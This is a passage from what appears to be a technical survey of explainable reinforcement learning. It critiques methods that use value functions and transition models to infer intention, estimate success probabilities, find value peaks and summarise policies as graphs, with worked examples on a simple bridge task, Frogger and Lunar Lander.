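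At S, the probability of ending in the river ranges from 0 to 0.2, depending on what the robot does. A robot that goes left has a quotient of 1, but because the scope is only 0.2, this is weak evidence that it intends to end in the river. Withholding judgement is right because a robot that goes left to save time behaves in exactly the same way.

The case study is a simulated car that hits a pedestrian on a slippery road, with a parked truck blocking the view. The model has about 120,000 states. The method compares the car only with reasonable policies, which excludes those that stop when nobody is near. Along the recorded path to the collision, the quotient was 0.73 and the scope was 0.18, which was not enough for a conclusion. The method then generated similar scenarios by changing the slipperiness of the road, the pedestrian's caution and the visibility. With 21 scenarios, the quotient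 reached 0.84 and the scope 0.50, and the method found evidence that the car was acting to hit the pedestrian. This took a little over five minutes on average. For a second car, the quotient settled at about 0.53, and the method reached no conclusion after 100 scenarios. A third car had a quotient of 0.14, which counted as evidence against intention.

The three cars differ much more clearly in this comparison than they did in the original collision. But the conclusion about the first car depends on a scope that barely reaches the threshold, and the procedure keeps adding scenarios until the averages allow a conclusion or it reaches its limit.

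An agent can also seem to intend an outcome when it is only taking a faster route. Suppose the bridge fails six times in ten, falling into the river carries no penalty and γ is 0.3. Going left is then worth 1.2 and going right 0.9, so the robot goes left to arrive sooner. At S, its quotient for the river is 1 and the scope is 0.6, although the river adds nothing to its return. Cano Córdoba and colleagues claim to provide only incomplete evidence of intention, partly because a policy doesn't show what the agent believes.

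Model checking gives exact answers about the model, but those answers may be wrong for the real road if, for example, the model has the wrong braking distance on ice. A neural-network policy adds another difficulty, because the analyst has to convert it into a list of actions for the model's states. If the network is deterministic, the analyst can run it once for each relevant state, which is easy for 120,000 states. This is much harder if the network takes camera images as input and the model contains only positions and speeds.

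Statistical model checking is an alternative that takes less computation because it estimates the probability from simulated runs. With 1,000 runs, an estimate of 0.2 has a margin of error of about 0.025 at the 95 per cent level. This is accurate enough for the bridge, but 1,000 runs are too few for rare accidents. If a failure happens once in 10,000 runs on average, a batch of 1,000 will contain no failures about nine times in ten.

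### Telling people the chance of success

Someone working beside a robot needs explanations in sentences, rather than the graph or quotient an analyst may want. In *The Impact of POMDP-Generated Explanations on Trust and Performance in Human-Robot Teams*, Wang, Pynadath and Hill generate explanations from the robot's decision model. The model is a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), used for tasks where the agent can't see the state directly and has to work with a probability for each state it might be in. The 2016 system mentioned in the first section, which tells people how likely each outcome is, belongs to this line of work.

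The aim is for people to trust the robot when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong. Earlier studies had shown that handwritten explanations could keep a team effective even when its system sometimes failed, and a companion paper, *Trust Calibration within a Human-Robot Team* (Wang, Pynadath and Hill, 2016), compares automatic explanations for the same purpose. According to *Explainable robotic systems*, by Cruz, Dazeley and colleagues (2020), explanations improved transparency, trust and team performance in a simulated task. The gain in performance is more informative than the gain in trust, because people can also come to trust an unreliable robot.

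Cruz and colleagues reduce the explanation to one number, the probability that an action will end in success. "I went left because its Q-value is −0.181" means nothing to most people, while "it has a 73.6 per cent chance of reaching the goal" does. They estimate this number in three ways:

- **From memory.** The agent remembers each action it took during an episode. The estimate for an action in a state is the number of times it took that action in episodes that ended in success, divided by the number of times it took it at all.
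- **From learning.** The agent fills in a second table beside its Q-table, using the same kind of update but with γ = 1 and a signal of 1 for success and 0 otherwise in place of the reward. This is the reachability equation, learned from experience.
- **From Q-values.** The agent needs no extra storage, because a formula turns each Q-value into a probability.

For the last method, they assume that a Q-value is roughly the final reward R shrunk by γ once per step, which gives an estimate of the number of steps left. They then convert it with

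success ≈ (1 − σ) × ( ½ log₁₀(Q / R) + 1 )

and limit the result to between 0 and 1. Here σ is the chance that an action doesn't have its intended effect. They chose the logarithm and its constants to make the curve resemble the results of the other two methods, so the formula doesn't follow from the definition of Q.

Twenty simulated robots were trained to find a table in a building with six rooms, where some exits end the episode in failure. Errors were measured against the memory estimate, which was treated as correct. When actions always worked as intended, the Q-value formula was typically off by 8 to 10 percentage points at the first room, and the learned table by 11 to 13. When one action in ten could go wrong, the formula did slightly better, and the learned table's error for going right was as large as that of a control made by adding random noise to the memory estimate.

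This comparison is probably unfair to the learned table. The memory estimate counts every episode since the start of training. If a robot fails in its first 50 attempts at a route and succeeds in the next 50, the memory gives 0.5, while the table, which gives recent attempts more weight, is close to 1. The table's figure better describes the robot now. Cruz and colleagues attribute the table's higher estimates to its lack of discounting, but a probability shouldn't be discounted.

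### Reading a probability from a value

Since the Q-value formula needs no transition function and no second table, it would be very convenient if it worked. The bridge example also suggests a simpler conversion. Success pays +10 and failure −10, so without discounting, a success probability of h would give V = 10h − 10(1 − h) = 20h − 10. Rearranging gives h = (V + 10)/20. The table compares both conversions with the true probability, with σ set to 0:

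| State and action | True probability | (Q + 10)/20 | Formula of Cruz and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| S, left | 0.8 | 0.77 | 0.87 |
| S, right | 1 | 0.91 | 0.95 |
| B, forward | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.89 |
| D1, forward | 1 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| D2, forward | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The simple conversion is correct at B and D2, where the episode ends on the next step. At D1 success is certain, but the conversion gives 0.95 because discounting has lowered the value from 10 to 9. No formula that uses only V could fix this, because a value of 9 can mean either certain success two steps away or an attempt on the next step to cross a bridge that holds 95 per cent of the time. To tell these apart, we need to know how long the agent will take, which V doesn't store.

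The logarithmic formula ranks the two routes correctly here but underestimates the difference between them. Setting σ to 0.2 to allow for the bridge would lower every entry by a fifth, including those for the detour, which never fails. Distance causes larger errors. With γ = 0.9, the formula would give a success probability of 0 for a robot certain to reach a goal 50 steps away. The logarithm is undefined for negative Q-values.

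This also casts doubt on the most realistic test of the formula, in which a robot arm sorted six objects using camera images. After training, the formula gave the arm a 59 per cent chance of success if it grabbed an object and 38 per cent if it moved left. A perfect run takes 18 steps and earns 3 points, 0.4 for each of the first five objects and 1 for the last. If these rewards arrive at even intervals, discounting reduces their value at the start to about 1.1. The formula would then give an arm that never failed a success probability of only about 79 per cent. Cruz and colleagues had no memory estimate for this task to compare the numbers with.

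### Large tasks and long forecasts

As with the Frogger tables, each added feature multiplies the number of states that these methods must list. In the model of the car accident, the pedestrian can stand in 976 places, so adding a second pedestrian could increase the number of states from 120,000 to about 117 million. The number of possible paths grows even faster. With three outcomes per step, there are 243 paths of five steps and almost 3.5 billion paths of 20 steps. Calculating dₙ avoids listing the paths by merging all those that meet in the same state, but this helps only while the states fit in memory.

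Describing states more coarsely makes the task smaller, but it can remove distinctions that matter. Suppose a route crosses two bridges that both hold in dry weather and fail in floods, and 80% of days are dry. If the state leaves out the weather, each one-step probability of 0.8 is correct, but the chain gives a 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 chance of crossing both bridges. The true chance is 0.8, because the second bridge holds whenever the first does.

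It is also hard to tell from the graph alone whether a description is good. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues give the example of an agent that is rewarded for going up at a green light, which is rare, and penalized for going up at a red one. A description that merges green with yellow makes the agent's actions look more predictable on average than one that merges yellow with red, but it hides the only decision that earns a reward.

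Small errors in P also build up over many steps. If a route has ten bridges, each with a true reliability of 0.8, the chance of crossing them all is 0.11. A model that puts the reliability at 0.85 forecasts 0.20, almost twice as high. The interval from 50 recorded crossings, 0.67 to 0.89, gives forecasts from 0.02 to 0.31. In general, if the model puts at most a share ε of the probability on the wrong next states at each step, its forecast after n steps misplaces at most nε. With an error of 1 per cent per step, the bound after 20 steps is 20 per cent.

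Long forecasts may also lead to states with no data. In the Overcooked run with the missing plate, the agent later reached a situation that had never occurred in the 1,500 recorded episodes. It stood at the serving counter holding soup, with an onion in its way, and alternated between two useless actions. This is when a person would most have wanted an explanation, but the graph had no node for the situation and so could not be used to forecast what would happen next.

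### Consequences without preferences

Even a perfect forecast doesn't show what the agent was trying to achieve. In all these methods, a person supplies the outcome of interest, whether as a condition, a desire or a harmful event. In the method of van der Waa and colleagues, the designer can also label each outcome as good or bad. If the person picks an outcome that doesn't affect the agent's rewards, the probabilities may be accurate but unrelated to the agent's choice.

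Even when the goal is known, transition probabilities aren't always enough to explain an agent's choice. One explanation that Cruz and colleagues suggest for their robot is that it moved right because that had the highest probability of success. The same kind of explanation happens to fit the bridge robot's choice when γ = 0.9. When γ = 0.5, however, the robot prefers the bridge to a detour that always succeeds, and explaining that choice requires the rewards and the discount factor as well as P.

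## Combining value and transitions to find turning points and likely paths

The simplest way to combine the two functions is to compare a state's value with the values of the states that can follow it. The agent is at a peak if every next state has a lower value, and at a low point if every next state has a higher one. Sequeira and Gervasio built part of their Frogger system on this comparison.

The system keeps Q, V (the highest Q-value in each state), visit counts and the transition probabilities estimated from those counts. It searches them for "interestingness elements", a term from data mining for patterns that may deserve a person's attention. Sequeira, Yeh and Gervasio (2019), in *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning through Introspection*, had presented an earlier version. The later user study tested four groups of elements:

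| Elements | Computed from | What they pick out |
|---|---|---|
| Frequent and infrequent states | visit counts | situations the agent met very often or hardly ever |
| Certain and uncertain executions | action counts | states where the agent nearly always did the same thing, or did many different things |
| Minima and maxima | V and the estimated P | low points and peaks of value |
| Sequences | V, the estimated P and action counts | a likely path from a low point to a peak |

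Sequeira and Gervasio don't call these elements explanations. The elements point to moments worth watching, and the viewer has to do the interpreting.

### Local minima and maxima

The definitions use every state s′ that the agent has ever reached in one step from s:

s is a local minimum if V(s) ≤ V(s′) for every such s′

s is a local maximum if V(s) ≥ V(s′) for every such s′

The transition function supplies only the list of next states. The size of each probability doesn't matter, so a transition that happened once counts as much as one that happened a thousand times. The list also includes the states reached by every action the agent tried in s, even actions it later stopped taking.

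The best of the three Frogger agents encountered 348 different states, of which seven were maxima and four were minima. At the maxima, the frog sat on a log facing a lilypad, one jump from the reward. At the minima, the frog was in a bottom corner of the map or a new frog was appearing. Sequeira and Gervasio interpret maxima as goals the agent has learned and minima as adverse situations it should avoid or escape.

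### The definitions on the bridge

The bridge task is small enough to check this interpretation by hand. With γ = 0.9 and a value of 0 for both terminal states, the result is odd:

| State | Value | Values of next states | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| S | 8.1 | 6 (B), 9 (D1) | neither |
| B | 6 | 0 (goal), 0 (river) | maximum |
| D1 | 9 | 10 (D2) | minimum |
| D2 | 10 | 0 (goal) | maximum |

D1 counts as a low point even though it is on the best route and has the second-highest value in the task. B, where the robot falls one time in five, counts as a peak. S is the only place where the robot has a decision to make, but it counts as neither a peak nor a low point.

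Discounting causes the result at D1. When a state has one certain successor and the transition gives no reward, V(s) = γV(s′). If V(s′) is positive, V(s) is always lower, so every state in a sequence without branches is a local minimum. The effect reverses when values are negative. With γ = 0.9, a state that leads with certainty to one with a value of −10 has a value of −9, which makes it a local maximum even though it leads to a worse state.

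B is a maximum because terminal states have value 0 by convention, whether the robot has just earned 10 or lost 10. Any state with a positive value is therefore a maximum if every step from it ends the episode. B would remain a maximum as long as the bridge failed less than half the time.

One could set the values of the goal and the river to the rewards the robot receives there, 10 and −10. B's value would then correctly lie between those of its two outcomes, making B neither a minimum nor a maximum, but D1 would still be a minimum because of discounting. To correct for this too, one can compare V(s) with R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′), the reward for each outcome plus the discounted value of the next state. D1's value then equals that of its only outcome, 9.

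Unfortunately, if the values are accurate, this correction removes every low point, because no state is then strictly worse than everything that can follow it. By the Bellman equation, V(s) is the average worth of the outcomes of the best action, and those outcomes can't all be better than their own average. Strict minima exist only because the original comparison leaves out the discount and the reward on the way. They therefore show that a reward is some distance off, which may have nothing to do with difficulty.

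This problem is less severe in Frogger than in the bridge example. The game continues after each reward, and most states have many recorded successors, some better and some worse, so long rows of minima are unlikely. But a new frog appears at the bottom after both deaths and successes, and these states were always minima. A viewer who takes them for adverse situations would misread the ones that follow a success.

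The classification also depends on what the agent has tried. A robot that has never gone left has only D1 recorded as a successor of S, so S is a minimum for it. After one trip to the bridge, S is no longer a minimum, because B is worse than S. Sequeira and Gervasio suggest that their best agent had more minima and maxima (11 in total, compared with five for each of the others) because it had learned the task more solidly. They may be right, but further exploration can also remove these points, so their number is a poor measure of knowledge.

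### The most likely path to a valued state

To show how an agent gets from a low point to a peak, Sequeira and Gervasio turn the recorded transitions into a graph like the policy graphs of the previous section, but with a separate node for every state. They estimate the agent's action probabilities from the counts, as n(s, a)/n(s). The search then has three steps:

1. Choose a starting state and a set of possible targets. In the study these were a minimum and the maxima.
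2. Find the most likely path from the start to each target.
3. Choose the target for which (path probability) × V(target) is highest.

The probability of a path is the product of the probabilities of its steps. The accepted manuscript has a sum sign in this formula, which must be a mistake. With a sum, two certain steps would give a probability of 2, and a path would score higher just for being longer. Anyone reusing the method should check the formula in the published article and the released code.

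The second step uses a variant of Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard method for finding the shortest route through a network by adding up the lengths of its edges. The usual way to make it find the most likely path is to set each edge's length to −log(probability). Adding these lengths corresponds to multiplying the probabilities, so the shortest path is the most likely one. Probabilities never exceed 1, so the lengths are never negative, as Dijkstra's algorithm requires.

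In the pooled record from earlier, the robot went left on a quarter of its trips. If the search starts at S, the path to B scores 0.25 × 6 = 1.5 and the path to D2 scores 0.75 × 10 = 7.5, so the search returns S, D1, D2. This path summarizes the robot's strategy well but stops one step before the goal, because the goal's value of 0 makes its score 0. If the search starts at a minimum, as it did in the study, it returns only D1, D2, which leaves out the choice of route.

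The probability of a single path can also understate the agent's chance of reaching a target, and the gap grows with the number of other ways to get there. In the windy version of the bridge, where the robot often has to return to S and try again, the direct path to the goal has a probability of 0.4, but the probability of eventually reaching the goal is 0.8.

Multiplying by V can make the search pick the wrong target when values are negative. Suppose one target has a value of −1 and a path probability of 0.9, and another has a value of −5 and a path probability of 0.1. Their scores are −0.9 and −0.5, so the search picks the second, which is both worse and less likely. This is a realistic worry because one of the Frogger agents never reached a lilypad in its test games and received only penalties.

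### Three players and 77 viewers

Sequeira and Gervasio wanted to know whether clips based on these elements give people a correct picture of an agent's strengths and weaknesses. They trained three agents with known differences. The optimised agent sees cars at a moderate distance. The far-sighted agent sees them at more than twice that distance, which makes it hesitate on the road until it runs out of moves. The water-fearing agent receives −10,000 for a death in the river, where the others receive −200, and its training taught it never to jump towards the logs. These are the results of each agent's 2,000 test games:

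| Agent | Average level | Deaths in river | Deaths by car | Lives lost to move limit | Lives lost per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimised | 4.6 | 2,395 | 1,051 | 14 | 1.7 |
| Far-sighted | 2.0 | 411 | 888 | 3,027 | 2.2 |
| Water-fearing | 1.0 | 0 | 3,604 | 2,396 | 3.0 |

The researchers recruited 82 people online and excluded five who failed most of a quiz on the rules or rushed through the survey. The remaining 77 each saw six of 11 kinds of summary, chosen at random, with clips of all three agents side by side. They believed they were watching human players. For each agent, they marked the parts of the map where it spends most of its time and where it needs practice. They also rated how much they agreed that the agent can reach advanced levels and that it needs help.

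The researchers scored the answers by comparing them with the agents' records in the test games. The table uses the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the two, which is 0 when the distributions match and 1 when they differ as much as possible. The first two columns are averages over the three agents. The last two show how well viewers judged the agents relative to one another.

| Clips shown | Time spent | Practice needed | Relative level | Relative need for help |
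|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maxima | 0.46 | 0.34 | 0.28 | 0.03 |
| Minima | 0.36 | 0.41 | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| Maxima and minima | 0.26 | 0.39 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| Certain | 0.34 | 0.39 | 0.09 | 0.02 |
| Uncertain | 0.20 | 0.36 | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| Certain and uncertain | 0.15 | 0.44 | 0.23 | 0.06 |
| Frequent | 0.22 | 0.26 | 0.00 | 0.73 |
| Infrequent | 0.46 | 0.49 | 0.92 | 0.03 |
| Frequent and infrequent | 0.28 | 0.16 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
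| One of each | 0.17 | 0.37 | 0.52 | 0.24 |
| Sequence | 0.22 | 0.32 | 0.12 | 0.02 |

The evidence against showing only an agent's bad moments is stronger than the evidence against showing only its good ones. Clips of minima alone misled viewers on all four questions. These viewers tended to think that all the agents fail equally, and they underrated the best one. Clips of maxima alone gave a poor idea of where the agents spend their time, with a divergence of 0.70 for the far-sighted agent. Adding minima reduced it to 0.33. However, viewers of maxima judged the relative need for help almost perfectly, and viewers of certain executions, which also show an agent at its best, did well in both relative comparisons.

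The mixture of frequent and infrequent states is the only summary that stays below 0.3 in every column. It was clearly the best at showing where each agent needs practice, and it uses neither V nor P. Frequent states alone were less dependable. They had the best score in the table for relative level but one of the worst for relative need for help. Showing one clip of each kind gave a poor idea of the agents' relative levels, and viewers were least confident after watching it. Sequeira and Gervasio suspect that the variety confused them.

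Viewers were most confident after watching a sequence, the summary that uses both functions most fully, and their relative judgements were good. The researchers recommend sequences when viewing time is short, but a sequence may save little time because it could last 80 steps, while four ordinary clips last 84 in total.

Each kind of summary received between 36 and 50 sets of answers. The researchers tested and confirmed that different summaries led to different answers, but they didn't test whether one divergence was significantly smaller than another, so no conclusion should rest on a difference like 0.04 versus 0.06. The study also had no summary based on the action gap, so it can't show whether any of these elements work better than HIGHLIGHTS.

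### Scores of 0.99 for the water-fearing agent

For the ratings of level and need for help, the researchers also scored each agent separately, using the Hellinger distance, which again runs from 0 to 1. All 11 summaries scored 0.99 for the water-fearing agent's level and 0.98 or 0.99 for its need for help. Taken at face value, these scores would mean that every summary failed almost completely.

The scoring method can produce them by itself. The researchers rescaled both the ratings and the game results to lie between 0 and 1, then modelled each as a normal distribution with an average μ and a standard deviation σ. The distance H between two such distributions is given by

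H² = 1 − √( 2σ₁σ₂ / (σ₁² + σ₂²) ) × e^( −(μ₁ − μ₂)² / (4(σ₁² + σ₂²)) )

The water-fearing agent finished every test game on level 1 and lost all three lives in every one, so its results have no spread. As σ₂ approaches 0, the square root approaches 0 and H approaches 1, however accurate the viewers are. With standard deviations of 0.25 for the ratings and 0.0001 for the results, H is 0.99 even if the two averages are identical. (With a standard deviation of exactly 0 it would be 1, so the calculation presumably used some tiny positive number.)

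Rescaling therefore accounts for very little of the 0.99. Although it can widen the gap between the averages, it can't add variation to a result that never varies. The score also can't be used to determine whether viewers misjudged this agent.

Rescaling probably matters more for the far-sighted agent, whose level scored 0.95 with clips of maxima, 0.48 with clips of minima and 0.73 with both. Rescaling turns the neutral answer on a five-point scale into 0.5, and the agent's average level of 2.0 into a number that depends on the highest level in the data. If the highest level were 6, for example, the average would become 0.2, and a viewer who cautiously chose the middle of the scale would count as badly wrong. The 0.95 is therefore less reliable than the comparisons between agents, although it looks like the most dramatic evidence that good moments mislead.

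The practice question has a different flaw, which is that Sequeira and Gervasio took the number of deaths in each region as the correct answer and left out lives lost to the move limit. The water-fearing agent never died in the river because it never tried to cross it. A viewer who noticed this and answered that the agent needs practice on the river would lose marks, although the researchers say that jumping onto logs is its main difficulty. For the far-sighted agent, the measure leaves out 70 per cent of the lives it lost.

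A simpler check did find the problem with the water-fearing agent. The system compares an agent's maxima with the designer's list of goals and reports any maxima that aren't on it. In Frogger, the list contained the states facing a lilypad. All three of the water-fearing agent's maxima were unexpected, while the other two agents had no unexpected maxima. The highest of the three had water ahead, a car behind and the edge of the map to one side. The check is probably more useful to a developer than any of the clips, though it needs a carefully written list. If the bridge robot's designer listed only the goal itself, the check would report both B and D2, because value peaks just before the reward.

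### From tables to networks

The Frogger system needs a list of states that the agent visits repeatedly. An agent that sees camera images may never receive exactly the same input twice, so it has no useful table of successors. Sequeira and Gervasio (2023), in *IxDRL*, replaced the tables with the agent's own networks. Their software runs the trained agent, reads the networks' outputs at each step and turns them into as many as seven scores between −1 and 1:

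| Score | What it uses | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Value | V | how good the situation is, compared with the best and worst in the recorded runs |
| Goal conduciveness | V over the latest steps | how quickly value is rising or falling |
| Incongruity | V and the reward | how far the last step differed from what V predicted |
| Confidence | the policy | how strongly it favours some actions over others |
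| Riskiness | Q, or the policy | best minus worst Q-value, or the gap between the two most probable actions |
| Stochasticity | a network that predicts a distribution | how widely the possible results vary |
| Familiarity | several learned dynamics models | how closely their predictions of the next state agree |

Goal conduciveness replaces minima and maxima. It tracks value along the path the agent took, so it needs no transition function, but discounting and the zero value of terminal states distort it in the same way as they distort minima and maxima.

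Incongruity corrects this. It is r + γV(s′) − V(s) divided by the range of rewards, and the numerator is much like the difference in the Q-learning update. The numerator is 0 at every step of the detour, +4 after a safe crossing of the bridge and −16 after a fall. The comparison that eliminated minima is therefore good at detecting surprises, although it can detect a fall only after it has happened.

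Stochasticity could give a warning before the robot steps onto the bridge, but the printed formula gives the same score to a bridge that fails half the time as to one that never fails. For an agent that predicts a probability for each of many possible returns, the formula first computes a number D, which is 0 if one return is certain, about 0.5 if all are equally likely, and 1 if half the probability lies at each extreme. The score for an action is 1 − 4|D − 0.5|. With possible returns from −10 to 10, the robot's bridge has a D of 0.4 and a fairly high score of 0.6. A bridge that fails half the time has a D of 1 and one that never fails has a D of 0, so both score −1.

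The researchers tried the software on three agents, with 1,000 recorded runs of each. The first played Breakout, in which a paddle bounces a ball against a wall of bricks. The second controlled Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. The third commanded an army in a custom battle in the strategy game StarCraft II and achieved its objective in 36 per cent of runs.

Hopper's confidence in how to move its foot joint peaked as it prepared to jump and was lowest in mid-air, when the foot has little effect. For Breakout, the researchers averaged the scores over each run and grouped similar runs without using points or remaining lives. The groups matched recognisable stages of the game, such as early failures and late attempts to hit the last few bricks. However, two of the five groups consisted of runs with the same length and score, which almost any sensible method would have put together. The researchers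 chose five groups for convenience, although 14 scored best on their statistical criterion.

In StarCraft II, the researchers trained a separate model to predict each score from 529 readable features, then used Shapley values to estimate how much each feature contributed to its predictions. Value depended mostly on the distance to the enemy's main building, the health of both armies and whether the agent was attacking that building. In one run, the agent's confidence in how to use its aircraft dropped suddenly as they turned away from the building to help ground troops. These results are plausible, but they describe the separate model, which only imitates the agent's scores. That model predicted goal conduciveness and incongruity too poorly to be useful for either, so this analysis couldn't explain the turning points.

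None of the seven scores replaces the search for likely paths. Familiarity is a rough substitute for the visit counts that did so well in Frogger, but computing it requires dynamics models, which only Hopper had. Sequeira and Gervasio didn't test the new scores with users, and the Frogger results can't replace such a test because almost all the definitions have changed.

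## Combining value and transitions to summarise a whole policy

The best Frogger agent visited 348 different states, and a graph with one node per state would be unreadable. Most tasks have far more states. The policy graphs described earlier are smaller because they merge states into abstract states, but an analyst has to choose the features that define the groups. A value function can help form the groups automatically. This assumes that an agent treats states with similar values alike.

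### Splitting states by their effect on value

Topin and Veloso (2019), in *Generation of Policy-Level Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, call such a summary an Abstract Policy Graph. The agent takes a single action throughout each node, and each edge carries the probability of moving to another node. To build the graph, an analyst needs the trained agent's policy (which has to be deterministic), its V and a set of recorded transitions, which may come from training. The states must also have yes-or-no features, such as "on the bridge". The algorithm works as follows:

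1. Discard every transition in which the agent took an action that its final policy would not take.
2. Sort the remaining transitions into one group per action.
3. In each group, compute the importance of each feature for V.
4. Find the group and feature with the highest importance. If it is above a threshold ε, split that group by that feature.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until no importance exceeds ε.
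6. For each group, compute the share of its transitions that lead to each other group. Transitions that end the episode lead to one extra node.

The importance of feature f in group c is

I_f(c) = (q₀ − q₁) × √(p₀ p₁)

where q₀ and q₁ are the average values of the states without and with the feature, and p₀ and p₁ are the shares of such states in the group. The algorithm ignores the sign when it looks for the highest importance.

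For the bridge robot, the "forward" group contains B, D1 and D2, with values of 6, 9 and 10. If all three appear equally often, "on the bridge" has an importance of (9.5 − 6) × √(⅔ × ⅓) = 1.65, and "on the last stage of the detour" has 1.18. The threshold then determines the graph:

| ε | Nodes, apart from the ending |
|---|---|
| 2.7 | S; B, D1 and D2 together |
| 1 | S; B; D1 and D2 together |
| 0.4 | S; B; D1; D2 |

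Topin and Veloso set ε to the smallest difference between the Q-values of the best and second-best actions, which is 2.7 here. The resulting graph correctly shows the robot going right at S and then forward until the episode ends, but it omits the bridge.

They justify the rule by interpreting the importance as the expected change in V when the feature changes. But √(p₀ p₁) is never more than ½, so the importance is at most half the difference in average value, and much less for rare features. If a flood comes one day in 1,000 and lowers V(B) from 10 to −10, its importance is only 0.63. A feature's effects can also cancel out in the average. Suppose that exactly one of two river crossings is open, chosen at random, and the robot is equally likely to be at either. "At the first crossing" and "the first crossing is open" together determine whether the robot can cross, but neither alone changes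 the average value, so the algorithm would never split on them.

The running time is at most proportional to |F|² × n, for |F| features and n transitions. Computing every feature's importance takes one pass through a group of transitions, with |F| operations per transition. Each split fixes one feature, so no transition can go through more than |F| splits. With 15 features and a million transitions, that is roughly 225 million basic operations, which a modern computer handles easily.

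The splits also explain single decisions, because they show which features put a state in its node. Topin and Veloso add that the agent is oblivious to changes in the other features, but this isn't always true, because the algorithm groups states by action before it considers any feature. Suppose weather is a feature and the robot goes left only on dry days. Every state in the "left" group is then dry, so the weather can't split the group and the explanation omits it, although a flood would make the robot go right.

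### Tests on a production task

Topin and Veloso tested the algorithm on PrereqWorld, a family of artificial tasks in which an agent has to make a particular item. Making one item may require others, which the agent usually uses up. Each feature records whether the agent has a certain item, so a task with m items has 2ᵐ states. The researchers generated 100 random tasks for each setting and computed the optimal policies and values exactly.

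They checked whether the graphs identified the important features of a state in a problem with 15 items, or 32,768 states. The graphs classified more than 93 per cent of the features correctly when given only 10 per cent of the non-terminal states, and 98.7 per cent when given 80 per cent of them. The graphs also stayed small, with the number of nodes growing more slowly than the number of items as the number of states rose from 32 to over a billion.

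PrereqWorld suits the method unusually well, however. The agent loses one point per step until it finishes, and there is no discounting, so V depends only on the expected number of steps left. If two states are equally far from the goal and the agent takes the same action in both, they probably belong to the same part of the plan. Episodes also end in only one way, so putting all endings in one node causes no problems. On the bridge task, the algorithm would put the goal and the river in the same node, making a fall look the same as a safe crossing.

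### Equal values, different futures

Suppose the analyst fixes this by giving the goal and the river separate nodes, and the bridge's reliability is 0.95. B and D1 now share both the action "forward" and the value 9. In a group that contains only these two states, "on the bridge" has an importance of (9 − 9) × ½ = 0. No threshold, however small, makes the algorithm separate them. If both appear equally often in the record, the graph shows the last row of this table:

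| From | To D2 | To the goal | To the river |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 0 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| D1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B and D1 merged | 0.5 | 0.475 | 0.025 |

The merged row is wrong for both states, because a robot on the bridge is twice as likely to fall as the graph shows and a robot on the detour can't fall.

The numbers also depend on where the record comes from. The algorithm discards actions that the final policy wouldn't take, but it keeps states that the final policy no longer reaches. If the robot crossed the bridge often in training and now always goes right, its graph can still contain a 2.5 per cent chance of ending in the river. A record made after training would contain only D1 and give the correct result. Exactly equal values are rare in practice, but a threshold above zero merges nearly equal ones in the same way. (A later section proves a related limit on what a value reveals about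 the future.)

### Adding action and movement to the criterion

TripleTree, the method that Bewley and Lawry use to estimate V from a record, groups states by three kinds of similarity instead of one. It is a decision tree. Each branching point compares one feature of the state with a threshold, and each leaf is an abstract state. The tree measures how mixed a set of recorded steps is in three ways:

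- **Action:** the chance that two steps drawn at random have different actions (or the variance, if actions are continuous).
- **Value:** the variance of the estimated values.
- **State change:** the variance of the change in each feature over the next step, rescaled and added up over all features.

Each possible split reduces these three measures by some amount, which we can call ΔA, ΔV and ΔD. The algorithm chooses the split with the highest

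w_A × ΔA/A₀ + w_V × ΔV/V₀ + w_D × ΔD/D₀

where A₀, V₀ and D₀ are the measures for the whole record, and the analyst sets the three weights. With weights of 1, 0 and 0, the tree imitates the policy. With 0, 1 and 0, it becomes a map of value, and with 0, 0 and 1, a map of movement. The algorithm keeps splitting the leaf that is most mixed, counting large leaves more, until it reaches a limit on the number of leaves.

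Splitting the merged group of B and D1 does not reduce ΔA or ΔV, but it makes the state changes more uniform, because "forward" takes the robot to a different place from each state. Any positive weight on state change therefore favours the split. The algorithm might still not separate B and D1 if it uses up its leaves elsewhere, or if both steps move the robot the same distance in the same direction.

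TripleTree counts transitions by stays rather than by single steps. A stay is an unbroken run of steps within one leaf. For leaves L and L′,

P(L′ | L) = (stays in L that end with a move to L′) / (all stays in L)

The dwell time is the average length of the stays in L that end with a move to L′. For example, suppose a graph merges D1 and D2 into one node, and every robot that enters at D1 takes exactly two steps to reach the goal. Counting stays gives this result, because every stay in the node lasts two steps and ends with a move to the goal. Counting single steps gives the node a probability of 0.5 of leading back to itself and 0.5 of leading to the goal. From these probabilities, we would wrongly predict that half the robots arrive after one step and an eighth are still on the path after three.

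### What the weights cost

Bewley and Lawry first tested TripleTree on a simulated vehicle on a straight road with a wall at each end. The state has two features, position and speed, and the vehicle can accelerate slightly in either direction. They varied the rewards for speed and for hitting each wall to produce four different agents, recorded 10,000 steps of each, and grew trees of up to 200 leaves.

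Putting all the weight on one criterion always gave the best predictions for that criterion. With equal weights, the trees needed more leaves to predict action and state change accurately, with the largest gap at around 50 to 100 leaves, but ended with almost the same error. Equal weights increased the error more for value, because in some regions value varied a great deal while the action and the movement stayed the same. After testing 21 combinations, the researchers chose weights of 0.2 for action, 0.6 for value and 0.2 for state change. This combination keeps the worst of the three errors low on this road, but another task may need different weights.

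They then applied the method to a strong agent in Lunar Lander, using 100,000 steps and equal weights, and chose a tree with 450 leaves. The errors fell much less than on the road, especially for state change. The tree still showed a weakness that the agent's high score hid. The task is symmetric, but the agent gets more value when it lands from the left. When it comes from the right, it follows a wider curve and sometimes misses the landing zone, so it has to shuffle along the ground. It also tends to overshoot when it corrects a tilt to one side, but not to the other.

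A graph with 450 nodes is too large to read, so these findings came from coloured maps of two features at a time and from simulated paths between regions. Each path joins leaves that the agent moves between with high probability, but the agent may never have followed the whole path. Developers can best use the paths as suggestions of what to look for in real runs.

### Groups from inside the network

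An agent that sees only screen images has no features such as "speed" to split on. Ben Zrihem, Zahavy and Mannor (*Visualizing Dynamics*, 2016) group states by the activity they produce in the network's last hidden layer. They recorded 120,000 game states from a deep Q-network and used t-SNE, which places similar items close together on a map, to reduce each state's 512 activity levels to two coordinates. They added the value estimate as a third. A clustering algorithm then formed 20 groups, placing each state in the group closest to that state and its neighbours in time so that the groups would follow the course of the game.

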